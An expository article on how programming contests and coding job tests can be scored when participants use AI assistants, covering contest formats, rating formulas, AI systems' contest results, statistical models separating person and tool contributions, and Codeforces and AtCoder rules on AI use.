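# Evaluating programming competitions when participants are allowed to use AI assistants

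## What programming contests and coding tests measure, and what AI can now solve

In a programming contest, people write programs to solve set problems within a time limit. Employers use similar tests when they hire software engineers. Both rely on the assumption that whoever submits the better program is the better programmer, at least at this sort of problem. AI assistants (language-model tools that suggest, write, explain or debug code when asked) weaken that assumption, because the person who submits a program may have done little of the work. AI agents weaken it further, because they write code, run it, read the results and try again without a person prompting each step. Organisers and employers can forbid such tools, allow some of them, or design the contest or test around them, and the choice changes what a result means.

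### Contest formats

Most programming contests are algorithm contests, where problems have right answers and a program either passes or fails. A typical problem might ask for the shortest route through a network of a hundred thousand roads, with limits on running time and memory. The obvious program often gives correct answers but would take hours on the largest inputs. Contestants spend most of their effort finding a method that is fast enough, and the rest coding it without mistakes.

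The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) traces its roots to 1970 and is open to university students. Teams of three have five hours to work on ten or more problems. Each team shares one computer, so its members have good reason to work out a method on paper before typing it. A submission earns credit only if it passes every hidden test. The team that solves the most problems wins, and ties go to the team with the lower total time. For each solved problem, that total includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier rejected submission. A problem solved at minute 90 after two rejections therefore adds 130 minutes to the team's total.

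The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, who compete alone. They get three problems on each of two days, with up to 100 points per problem and no penalty for a wrong submission, according to *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of competitive programming that draws on 37 interviews and a survey of 207 contestants. Each problem has subtasks with different limits on the input, so a slow but correct method still earns some of the points. The 2026 rules, summarised in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), allow 50 submissions per problem and add up a contestant's best result on each subtask, even when those results come from different submissions.

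Between these events, contestants practise and compete online. Codeforces, which Pan and colleagues call the largest and most influential platform, holds individual rounds of about two hours and five problems, with full solutions required and small penalties for wrong attempts. AtCoder, a Japanese platform, runs similar rounds. At the onsite ICPC and IOI events, staff search contestants at the door and seat them at machines on a closed local network. Online contestants compete from home, and nobody watches their screens, whatever the platform's rules on AI are.

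AtCoder also runs heuristic contests, which pose an optimisation problem with no known best answer and give more points for better solutions. *Beyond Pass/Fail*, which presents a benchmark of 40 past AtCoder problems of this type, describes one in which the program receives a large collection of pickup and delivery pairs on a grid. It must choose a set number of pairs and plan a tour that starts and ends at the depot and visits each pickup before its delivery. Shorter routes score higher. Nearly anyone can write a program that produces a legal route, so contestants compete to shorten it.

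The rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* show how such a contest guards against luck and over-tuning. Finalists work on one problem over two days and may resubmit every five minutes without penalty, but the ranking they see during the contest is provisional. Afterwards, AtCoder runs each finalist's last valid submission on fresh inputs, so a program gains no advantage if it happens to suit the earlier ones.

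### The online judge and the rating

All these contests depend on an online judge, a server that compiles each submitted program, runs it on hidden tests, checks its output, running time and memory use, and returns a verdict. In an algorithm contest the verdict is "accepted" or a reason for failure: wrong answer, time limit exceeded, run-time error or compilation error. An ICPC team learns only the verdict, while an IOI contestant also learns which subtasks the program passed, which gives a better idea of what to fix. Contestants therefore submit, read the verdict, correct the program and submit again.

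Online platforms condense a participant's results into a rating, a number that they update after each contest and that estimates the participant's strength from results against others. Codeforces uses a relative of the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

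where 1 stands for a certain win and 0.5 for an even match. Take a player rated 2400 against one rated 2000. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should win roughly ten times in eleven. After the game the rating moves in proportion to the gap between the result and E. In a chess-style system with a multiplier of 32, the favourite would gain about 3 points for winning and lose about 29 for losing. A Codeforces round has thousands of entrants instead of two, so the site adds up such probabilities over all opponents to get an expected place, and then compares it with the actual one.

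Codeforces gives each band of ratings a title and a colour. Pan and colleagues list the bands, from "newbie" at 1199 and below, through "grandmaster" at 2400, to "legendary grandmaster" at 3000 and above. A rating is meaningful only within one platform's pool of players. AtCoder calculates its ratings by a different formula. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* gives a rating of 3797 for the Belarusian contestant tourist, who topped the qualifying table for the 2026 algorithm final, but that is not equivalent to 3797 on Codeforces.

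### Coding tests for jobs

Employers mostly use three forms of test, often one after another. In a timed online test, the candidate has perhaps an hour or two to solve a few small algorithm problems in a browser, and an online judge marks the answers. Employers tend to use this test first because they can screen thousands of applicants at very little cost per head before any engineer spends time on an application.

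A take-home test is a longer task that candidates do unsupervised, in their own time and with their own tools. They might build a small application, find a fault in an existing one, or make a slow program faster. An engineer then usually reads the result. The task can be much more like the job than a contest problem is, and leading AI companies, including Anthropic, also use take-home tests. Their weakness has always been that the employer cannot see who did the work.

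In a live interview, the candidate writes code in a shared editor or on a whiteboard, usually for about an hour, while an interviewer watches and asks questions. The employer sees how the candidate reached the answer, including what they tried, what they noticed, and how they responded to hints. Live interviews are expensive because each one takes an hour of an engineer's time. Two interviewers may also judge the same performance differently.

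### What the scores are for, and what makes one good

Scores can be used to select teams, rank competitors or help decide who gets a job. In the ICPC, university teams advance from regional contests to continental championships and then to the World Finals, where each university may enter only one team. The north-western European regional on 29 November 2026 drew 139 teams from 75 universities. An Oxford team solved 10 of the 12 problems and came fourth, which qualified it for the European championship (University of Oxford, *Oxford team takes gold medal in the Northwestern European Regional Programming Contest*, 2026). AtCoder chose the 12 finalists for its 2026 algorithm division by the points they earned for top-30 places in its Grand Contests throughout 2025. Pan and colleagues describe competitive programming as a talent pipeline in which technology firms actively recruit medallists.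 Some firms have also run their own contests, such as Google's Code Jam and Meta's Hacker Cup.

A score's validity is how far it supports the conclusion someone draws from it, so validity depends on which of these uses the score serves. In sport, the score only has to show who did best under the rules, so it is valid as long as people followed them. Choosing a team requires a prediction, but an easy one, from one contest to another of the same type. An employer has to use an hour or two of work on small, self-contained puzzles to predict years of work on large programs with colleagues and changing requirements. This is a much harder prediction, and people in the industry were arguing about it well before language models could code.

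Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects lasting differences between the people. The rest is due to chance, such as a familiar problem, a bad night's sleep or a typing slip that wasted twenty minutes. In statistical terms, reliability is the variance of people's lasting levels divided by the variance of the scores. If the scores have a variance of 100 and lasting differences account for 80 of it, reliability is 0.8, and one would expect people to finish in much the same order on a second, equivalent test. Short tests are less reliable, because a single lucky problem in a test of three decides a third of the marks. A rating based on fifty contests is much more reliable. A score that is mostly chance can predict little, so validity needs reliability, but a reliable test is not always valid. For example, a typing test would rank applicants very consistently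 but would be poor evidence of who can design software.

Tests also lose information when most participants score at or near the maximum, which is called the ceiling effect. If 150 of the 200 people taking a four-problem online test solve all four, the employer can use the results to distinguish them from the other 50 but not to rank them. Contest organisers avoid this by including problems that hardly anyone solves, and the ICPC uses time penalties to separate teams that solve the same number. A heuristic contest has no ceiling as long as someone can still find a better solution.

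### What AI systems achieve alone

Until recently, AI systems could not solve the hardest contest problems. In 2025, OpenAI's systems came second in AtCoder's heuristic final, reached gold-medal level at the IOI and solved all twelve problems of the ICPC World Finals, where Gemini solved ten (Google DeepMind, 2025). In an April 2026 study, Pan and colleagues still placed models far below the best humans. They based this judgement, which held for about three months, on one leading model's 5.9% success rate on the hardest problems in a benchmark labelled by olympiad medallists.

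In July 2026 AtCoder held its World Tour Finals in Tokyo, with OpenAI as a sponsor, and an OpenAI agent competed against the human finalists in both divisions. The algorithm final had five problems, which AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists at 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. The agent solved all five and scored the full 8,300 points. The best human, competing as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The agent had no internet access. It combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released to the public that week, with a small program that let the model use more computation during the contest.

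In that final, the agent solved problems A, B and C in under an hour. It then made several failed attempts at D, solved it after about three hours, and finished E later still. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen, and that six months earlier the system could not have solved most of the set. No human solved C or E, so tour1st's 4,300 points must have come from A, B and D. The agent therefore took less than an hour to solve a problem that twelve of the world's best programmers could not solve in seven hours, and spent far longer on D, which a human also solved. Difficulty for people is only a rough guide to difficulty for AI, so problem setters cannot keep problems beyond AI's ability simply by making them harder for people.

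The organisers of the heuristic final, which had ended the day before, picked a problem intended to suit people better, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The agent still won. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho and had beaten OpenAI's model to the 2025 title, wrote that the agent had "completely demolished" the human field. He guessed that the humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that the figure is hard to predict.

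The IOI was held a month later in Tashkent, with nearly 400 contestants. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points out of 600, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). A system from the chip maker NVIDIA scored 535.4 on the same problems. The threshold for a gold medal, which goes to about the top twelfth of contestants, was 361.12.

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) describe the conditions of the run in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. The system worked on the problems during the competition, before their public release. Like the contestants, it had two five-hour sessions, no internet access and a limit of 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. The run was unofficial, and the IOI neither supervised it nor included it in the rankings. The system used up to 760 NVIDIA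 GB300 processors, far more computing power than a contestant has. Ficek and colleagues call the result a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

All that hardware ran an improvement loop that repeatedly generated, ran, scored and revised code. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote up to 200 candidate programs per problem. The system discarded those that did not compile, grouped the rest by similarity and submitted ten that differed from one another. The subtask scores and a selection of earlier programs then went into the model's instructions for the next round. In the fifth round, the model wrote 1,000 candidates, ran them on test inputs it had generated, and submitted the ten that ranked highest. The system thus generated up to 1,800 programs per problem to make 50 submissions, the same number a human contestant is allowed.

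The loop accounts for a large part of the score. On the IOI 2025 problems, an earlier version of the same system averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 after five rounds. *Beyond the Verdict* found the same pattern with a different system on the 2026 problems. Its expected score rose from 240.49 before any revision, well short of the gold cutoff, to 385.46 after four rounds, just above it. NVIDIA's lead over Xu did not depend on one good run, but it was not guaranteed. Five later runs with the standard version of the method averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the weakest would have finished just behind the human champion.

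Someone entering an online round from home does not have 760 processors, so these results don't show what every participant could do with AI. But other systems have done well with less computation. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, had already won a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 humans with an agent that used about $1,300 of computation. The agent combined several existing frontier models and found a method that beat the problem setters' intended solution. Ficek and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, which uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. With the same five-round loop, it averaged 468 on the IOI 2025 problems, where 438.3 was enough for gold.

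## Why a score earned with AI help says little about the person

Someone who solves four out of five problems in an online round with an AI assistant may have done most of the thinking or almost none of it. Telling which requires two more scores, on the same problems or equally hard ones: the solo score, H, which the person achieves without AI, and the AI-alone score, A, which the AI achieves without the person. A contest that allows AI records only the joint score, J, which the two achieve together, but its organisers, or an employer who reads the result, want to know about the person.

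### Gains over the person and gains over the AI

The difference between a person's score with AI (J) and without it (H), J − H, measures how much AI help raised their score. Trials of AI assistance usually report some version of this difference. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that this comparison does not show whether the AI added to people's work or replaced it.

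A large gain from AI (J − H) often shows only that someone had a lot to gain, not that they use AI well. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) includes a trial in which 95 freelance programmers wrote a small web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, then a new AI coding assistant, finished about 56% faster, and less experienced programmers were among those who benefited most. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a six-week experiment with about 100 participants at ANZ Bank, in which developers who were less proficient in Python gained most. Because inexperience can raise J − H, it cannot be a plain measure of skill. The largest possible gain also depends on how well the person does alone, since someone who solves 95% of the problems without AI can gain at most five percentage points.

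J − H partly reflects how people use the tool. In the experiment behind *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, AI helped people of low ability more. Among people of equal ability, it helped those with accurate beliefs about their own ability more. People who know the limits of their knowledge can better judge when to take advice. But J − H also depends on the person's starting level and the strength of the tool, so it doesn't measure this judgement alone.

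The difference is also noisier than either score. Suppose J and H each have a reliability of 0.8, vary equally and correlate at 0.6. The reliability of J − H is then (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5, so half of the variation in people's gains is due to chance.

J − A is the amount the person added to what the AI would have achieved anyway. An employer who already pays for the AI should care about this figure, which can be negative. Its weakness is that A depends on how someone runs the AI. The earlier version of NVIDIA's olympiad system scored 304 points without its improvement loop and 502 with it, so a person who reached 400 with that model would have a J − A of either 96 or −102, depending on the baseline. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared chatbots alone with people using them. The chatbot's score differed from the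 joint score by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 when it could answer freely.

Whether a collaboration with AI looks helpful can also depend on what it is compared with. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pools 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

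### How a strong assistant hides differences between people

A simple model shows what happens to a ranking as the AI improves. Suppose a person solves a given problem with probability h and the AI solves it with probability a. Suppose also that the two work independently, and that the pair solves the problem whenever either of them would have solved it alone. The pair then fails only if both fail, so the joint probability of success is

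P = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)

For two people with solo probabilities h1 and h2 who use the same AI, the gap between their joint results is

P1 − P2 = (1 − h2)(1 − a) − (1 − h1)(1 − a) = (h1 − h2)(1 − a)

With AI help, the gap between two people's expected scores is therefore their original gap multiplied by the AI's failure rate. The table below compares a person who solves 60% of problems alone with one who solves 30%. Its last column gives the number of problems each must attempt before the expected gap equals two standard errors, a common minimum for treating a difference as real.

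| AI-alone success rate, a | Joint rate, stronger person | Joint rate, weaker person | Gap | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 0.920 | 0.860 | 0.060 | 216 |
| 0.98 | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.006 | 2,416 |

The last column comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions. With n problems each, the standard error is the square root of [P1(1 − P1) + P2(1 − P2)]/n. Setting the gap equal to twice this and solving for n gives

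n = 4[P1(1 − P1) + P2(1 − P2)] / (P1 − P2)²

At a = 0.8, the terms in the square brackets are 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.0736 and 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.1204. Four times their sum is 0.776, and dividing by 0.06² gives 216. Once the AI is strong, n grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − a), so halving the AI's failure rate roughly doubles the length of the test. At five problems a round, the 2,416 problems needed at a = 0.98 would take more than 480 Codeforces rounds. If both people attempt the same problems, and the AI fails on the same ones for both, the requirement drops to about 116 problems at a = 0.8 and 1,196 at a = 0.98, which is still far more than any contest or hiring test includes.

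Subtracting H or A from J does not improve the ranking. In this model J − H equals a(1 − h), so at a = 0.8 the stronger person gains 0.32 and the weaker one 0.56. Ranking people by this gain would therefore put the weaker person first. J − A keeps them in the right order, at 0.12 and 0.06, but the gap is still 0.06 because the same amount is subtracted from both scores.

### Where the independence assumption fails

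The first of the model's two strong assumptions is that the AI's failures are unrelated to the person's. But a programmer and an AI that both learned the same standard methods will tend to miss the same problems. Amin (2026) includes a measure of this overlap in a theory of AI advice. The theory also covers people who become more confident without learning anything new, because they treat an AI recommendation as independent evidence when it rests on information they already have.

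Overlap changes the formula only slightly, making the gap (1 − a) times the difference between the two people's solve rates on the problems the AI fails. If the stronger person solves all of those and the weaker one none, the gap is 1 − a, which is only 0.02 at a = 0.98. Calculating the gap, though, requires knowing which problems each person and the AI solve, as well as how many. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a related theorem that a rule for combining human and AI answers using only their overall accuracies generally cannot do better than both.

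The second assumption, that the pair solves exactly the problems that at least one of them would have solved alone, matters more. It implies that J never falls below A. In practice, J often falls below A, because people can leave out information the AI needs or overrule correct output. In their main study, Chang and colleagues had 650 crowd workers each answer three multiple-choice questions alone and nine with a chatbot, in mathematics, physics or moral reasoning. On the mathematics questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people alone but significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. Users left things out or worded the question ambiguously, whereas the AI-alone runs supplied the full text. People using Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, sometimes caught its mistakes, and their mathematics scores did not fall below the model's own. The models were 25 points apart when they worked alone but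 only 5 to 9 points apart with users. A linear formula using both solo and AI-alone accuracy on each question predicted joint accuracy only moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63.

The assumption also implies that J cannot exceed H + A, since a pair would have no other source of solutions. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *CentaurEval*, found a J above that limit on programming tasks. They wrote 45 task templates with vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, and kept only those that leading models almost always failed. Copilot, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed 0.67% of the tasks alone. The 45 participants, students and recent graduates who regularly use coding agents, passed 18.89% alone and 31.11% with Copilot. The two solo rates add up to 19.56%, so the pairs must have solved tasks that neither would have solved alone.

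A person can also prompt an AI repeatedly, so a baseline that allows the AI only one attempt is harsh. With ten attempts, and a researcher to fix procedural failures, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 4.22%. That raises the limit to about 23%. This is still below the joint result, but just inside its confidence interval of 22.5% to 41.3%. The interval is wide because the percentages are based on 17 and 28 passes out of 90 trials.

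The extra solutions seem to come from participants and the AI steering each other. About half the participants adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI had proposed, such as another core algorithm, and 12 of the 15 strongest performers reported using it for strategy. A strong programmer who can recognise or make a good proposal may therefore gain more than the simple model allows, while a weak one may end up below A. Both effects widen the gap between people, but it is unclear by how much on ordinary contest problems, because Luo and colleagues chose tasks that the AI could not do.

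### Person, tool and how well they suit each other

Even when joint scores differ widely, the differences may not come from the people. Statisticians handle this by splitting each score into parts:

score = average + person + tool + (person × tool) + error

The person part of a score is how much better or worse someone does than others, averaged over tools. The tool part is how much better or worse people do on average with one assistant than with another. The person-by-tool interaction is how unusually well or badly someone does with a particular assistant, perhaps because they know how it tends to respond. Error is everything that would change on another day with other problems. If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores.

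Suppose the joint scores in a contest have a variance of 100, with 40 from the people, 30 from their tools, 10 from the interaction between person and tool, and 20 from error. If everyone brings their own assistant and keeps it for a second contest, everything except error repeats. The reliability is a respectable (40 + 30 + 10)/100 = 0.8, but only half of the repeatable variance reflects the person alone. If the organisers instead give everyone the same assistant, the tool variance disappears and the total falls to 70, of which 50 repeats. Reliability drops to 0.71, but the score is better evidence about the person, who now accounts for 40 of the 50 repeatable points instead of 40 of 80.

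When each person uses a different tool, no statistical method can separate the person's contribution to the score from the tool's. Suppose Ana scores 80 with one assistant and Ben scores 70 with another. Ana may be ten points better, or her assistant may be. If they then swap assistants, and Ana scores 72 while Ben scores 78, we can see that each scores eight points higher with the first assistant, and that Ana scores two points higher than Ben with the same assistant. Before the swap, person and tool were confounded, meaning that they varied together and nobody could tell their effects apart. Contestants who compete from home, some with paid plans and some without, never swap assistants, so these effects remain confounded in their scores.

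Research on programmers has the same difficulty. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compares a tutoring tool with general AI assistants for writing software tests. The researchers planned to give one group ChatGPT, but ethics-board restrictions meant that participants could use other assistants, and some used Claude, Gemini or GitHub Copilot Chat. The paper lists differences between these tools as a possible source of variation in the results. Pooling studies does not solve the problem if they omit these details. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, was meant to test whether the underlying model mattered, but the researchers dropped that analysis because specifications varied so much and several studies did not report the exact model.

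### Testing each person with and without AI

A crossed design separates the parts by testing the same people under every condition. The simplest version needs two sets of problems of matched difficulty, one assistant that everyone uses, and four groups to which the researchers assign people at random:

| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set 1 alone | Set 2 with AI |
| 2 | Set 1 with AI | Set 2 alone |
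| 3 | Set 2 alone | Set 1 with AI |
| 4 | Set 2 with AI | Set 1 alone |

Every person has both an H and a J. Each set appears equally often with and without AI, so a slightly harder set does not favour either condition. Each condition also comes first half the time, which spreads practice and fatigue evenly. Order matters more here than in most experiments because using AI can change how people work afterwards. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that people who had received AI help gave up sooner and did worse when they then worked alone. If everyone used the AI first, H would be too low and J − H too high. Balancing the order removes this bias from the group average but not from any one person's result, so a longer break between sessions also helps.

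The last step is to measure A by running the AI alone on the same problems, several times, under the same limits on time and submissions. To measure the person-by-tool interaction as well, the researchers need at least two assistants, and each person must attempt several problems with each one. Riedl and Rosas note that researchers cannot estimate this interaction with a single AI partner.

Luo and colleagues used a design of this kind. Their participants did two tasks alone and two with Copilot, over two sessions 24 hours apart. The order was balanced, and each problem appeared equally often in both conditions. This is enough to show that AI raised the group's pass rate, but we can learn very little about individuals from it, because each person can only score zero, one or two in each condition.

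Much of the interest in joint scores comes from those who want to rank AI systems rather than people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's 2025 position paper, which *UpBench* (2025) summarises, argues for "centaur evaluations", in which humans and AI systems solve tasks together. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) takes up the idea. Researchers who use joint scores to rank AI systems want to average out the differences between people, but an employer wants to measure those differences.

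In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate both the worker's skill and the AI agent's. They hired 93 freelancers for 386 sessions of realistic office work, from spreadsheets to legal documents, and randomly paired workers with one of five AI agents. Their model treats each session's score as the sum of the agent's skill, the worker's skill and error. After each session, it updates both skill estimates as a contest rating system would, changing the less certain one more. Workers who use several agents make it possible to compare those agents, much as common opponents make it possible to compare chess players who have never met. Random pairing also prevents good workers from being systematically matched with particular agents, which would confound the two skills.

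The estimates show that a tool's score when working alone can be a very misleading guide to its contribution to a joint score. Of the three agents that run in a text terminal, Gemini CLI scored highest alone, followed by Codex and then Claude Code. With human partners, the order was reversed.

Shao and colleagues divided workers into quarters by estimated skill and compared their results using AI agents with those of the same agents working alone. The top quarter beat the agent 74% of the time and the bottom quarter 27%. This gap is weaker evidence that the person still matters than it appears, because the comparison is partly circular. The sessions used to estimate a worker's skill also count toward the win rate, so a lucky session raises both. With about four sessions per worker, luck could account for a good deal of the difference. The workers also did no tasks without AI, so a high estimate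 may reflect skill at using agents or skill at the job itself. The model has no interaction term, so any special fit between a worker and an agent is counted as error.

### Is working well with AI a skill of its own?

If some people reliably get more out of AI than their solo ability would predict, then a score earned with AI help (J) measures something worth knowing, even if it is a poor guide to solo ability (H). To count as a separate skill, getting more out of AI would have to be distinct from ordinary competence, last over time and carry over across tools and tasks.

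The most direct evidence that the ability to work with AI is distinct from solo ability comes from Riedl and Weidmann's *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2025). They analysed data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions with and without AI. On average, GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. Riedl and Weidmann report that people with high solo ability still did best overall, but those with low ability gained most. They used item response theory, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Their main test compared a model with one ability per person to a model with two, one for solo work and one for work with AI. The two-ability model predicted the answers better, by about five standard errors, according to Riedl and Rosas's account of the analysis.

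Simple delegation does not explain the gains, because people also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. Those who improved most on these questions tended to improve most on the others too. Riedl and Weidmann found that "theory of mind", the capacity to infer what someone else knows, predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar preliminary result for perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity. Riedl and Rosas also report that people with no measured theory of mind got no benefit from AI, but the interval around that estimate runs from a clear loss to a clear gain, so it does not support that conclusion. All of these results concern short reasoning questions. The two models are the ones Chang and colleagues tested, and the subjects overlap,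 so the two studies may share data and should not count as independent confirmation.

In one programming study, students who did better on conventional tests also tended to do better with AI. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 university students in Zurich on vibe coding, which here means building an application by describing it in prose, without ever seeing the code. Everyone used the same model on the same platform, so differences in tools can't explain the differences in scores. The students copied one small application, added features to another and built a third from an unfamiliar design, and a grader who knew nothing else about them scored the results. Performance correlated with a conventional computer science test at 0.39, with general reasoning at 0.35 and with essay writing at 0.29.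 After controlling for reasoning, the correlation with computer science remained, even though the students could not read or edit any code, but the correlation with writing became too weak to distinguish from chance.

The computer science and writing scores together explained 21% of the variation in performance. Much of the other 79% is probably measurement error rather than a separate talent for working with AI, since three timed tasks make a short test. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without error. The computer science test had a reliability of about 0.73. If the vibe coding score had a reliability of 0.6, which is only a guess, the correlation between the two rises from 0.39 to 0.39/√(0.73 × 0.6), or about 0.59. On that assumption, ordinary competence accounts for a large part of the skill, though not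 all of it.

A different task can produce the opposite relationship. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game in which players tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Players with AI help finished with about 27 discs, against 22 for those without it. In later games, which everyone played unaided, the advantage shrank to a quarter of a disc, too little to distinguish from zero. Players who had scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it, with a correlation of −0.31. Perhaps people who simply followed the AI's suggestions did well while they had them but learned less. In such a setting, choosing people by J would favour those with lower solo scores.

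Evidence on whether the ability to work well with AI lasts is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)* makes the strongest case that it does. It draws on 18 years of chess tournaments in which people played with computer help, and on three rounds of a study of renju, a board game. Individuals performed consistently with AI over time, even after the researchers controlled for each player's strength and that of the AI. A general factor extracted from ChatGPT tasks also predicted later results on new tasks with different AIs, including Gemini, as one would expect of a transferable skill.

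*Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), by contrast, used logs from students and professional developers working with AI to identify habits, such as how much context they gave with a question. These habits predicted how well the work went and mostly changed little over time. The paper nonetheless concludes that they do not fit the traditional definition of a skill, which should hold across settings and improve with practice. It suggests that the habits changed little partly because nobody told the users how well they were working with the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier experiments, offers some support for this. Human–AI pairs tended to do better, relative to the better of the two alone, in studies where people received feedback on whether their answers were right. The habits' stability may therefore partly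 reflect a lack of coaching, in which case a low J would indicate that someone has not had the chance to learn.

Experience with AI does not reliably show who works well with it. Shao and colleagues found that workers who reported more familiarity with language models had somewhat higher collaboration estimates (correlation 0.30). In Zurich, students who used language models more often did somewhat worse (correlation −0.26). The two groups did different work and answered different questions about their habits, but a recruiter who took heavy AI use as a sign of skill would have been right only in the first group. The individual estimates are not a safe basis for judging people either. Shao and colleagues warn against using theirs to screen workers, and Luo and colleagues urge extreme caution about using their benchmark in recruitment or performance reviews.

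## Rules that permit some uses of AI and forbid others

A score earned with AI help shows little about the person, so most organisers of online contests try to keep AI out of the work they want to test. They rarely forbid it altogether, because contestants who read English slowly want a translation of the problem, and many programmers use editors that complete lines of code as they type. Organisers therefore have to decide which uses replace a contestant's thinking and which only save effort, and they have to reconsider as AI tools change.

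### The Codeforces rule

Codeforces introduced its rule on 14 September 2024, shortly after OpenAI released o1. According to The Decoder, o1 reached a rating of 1807 in simulated Codeforces contests. *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*, by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov (2024), lets contestants use AI to translate problem statements, but not to summarise or interpret them. For syntax and minor suggestions, they may also use code completion tools such as GitHub Copilot, which propose the next words or lines. AI may also write routine code, such as functions that read the input.

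Contestants may not give an AI any part of the problem to get code or a description of a solution. They also may not ask it to explain an error after the online judge has rejected a program. More generally, the rule forbids any help that "substitutes your own reasoning". It applies to everyone who takes part in a rated round but does not apply to practice.

Commenters on Mirzayanov's post raised cases that this principle does not settle. One asked how having an AI write code for Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard method for finding shortest paths) differed from pasting it from a prepared file, as many regular contestants do. Another liked to write in Python and wanted an AI to convert the program to C++, which runs faster. The idea would still be the contestant's own. A third replied that conversion takes time and skill, and that an AI might choose a faster data structure during the conversion,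 which could make a failing program pass.

Mirzayanov did not promise strict enforcement. He wrote that Codeforces had never been able to tell whether someone solved the problems alone or with a large team, and that he hoped most participants would keep following the rules. The text was still the same in April 2026, and Codeforces does not appear to have announced a change since. It has probably lasted because it depends on the contestant's reasoning, so better tools do not make it obsolete. But it is vague, and contestants must judge for themselves when a suggestion stops being minor.

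### AtCoder's algorithm contests

AtCoder runs three series of algorithm contests, called Beginner, Regular and Grand. It tried to write rules that people could follow without making that judgement, and had to rewrite them repeatedly.

| Rule from | Contests covered | AI use allowed during the contest |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Beginner | Any use, provided the contestant does not feed in the problem's own text or images, except to translate them |
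| November 2024 | Beginner and Regular | Translation, code completion for speed, conversion between programming languages |
| October 2025 | Beginner, Regular and Grand | Translation with a set prompt |

Under the first rule, contestants could not paste a problem into an AI but could type in whatever they liked after reading it, so they could get around the rule by describing the problem in their own words. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI* (2024) acknowledges that the rule did not fully protect people who worked as they had before AI. But AtCoder wanted participants to be able to tell easily whether they were breaking the rule, and the only other clear option it saw was to ban particular software.

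The rule covered only Beginner Contests because their problems are deliberately typical, and AI could already solve about half of them. For Regular and Grand Contests, AtCoder promised to choose problems that AI could not solve on its own. As an example of harmless help in those contests, it described using AI to write a slow program that tries every possibility. Contestants often compare such a program's output with that of their fast program to find mistakes. Having AI write it saves some typing in a Regular or Grand Contest, but the slow program may be a full solution in a Beginner Contest.

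By November 2024 AtCoder had switched to banning AI in its Beginner and Regular contests except for listed uses. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement* (2024) says that AI still had little effect on ratings, but that many users were unhappy and the contests had become much less enjoyable. When AtCoder later split the Regular Contests into two divisions, it exempted the upper one from these restrictions. It ended the exemption in July 2025 because, according to *Generative AI Rule Changes Regarding ARC Div. 1*, AI could by then solve many of the easier problems in that division. After that, only the Grand Contests remained open to AI.

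That lasted until Grand Contest 073, on 28 September 2025, when an AI solved problem C, which was worth 1,400 of the set's 4,800 points. Contestants who used it had broken no rule. But as far as the administrator, maroonrk, knew, only AI on paid plans could solve the problem, so a contestant's rank could depend on paying for a subscription. In *About the AI Usage in AGC073*, maroonrk apologised and admitted to having been overconfident about choosing problems that AI could not solve.

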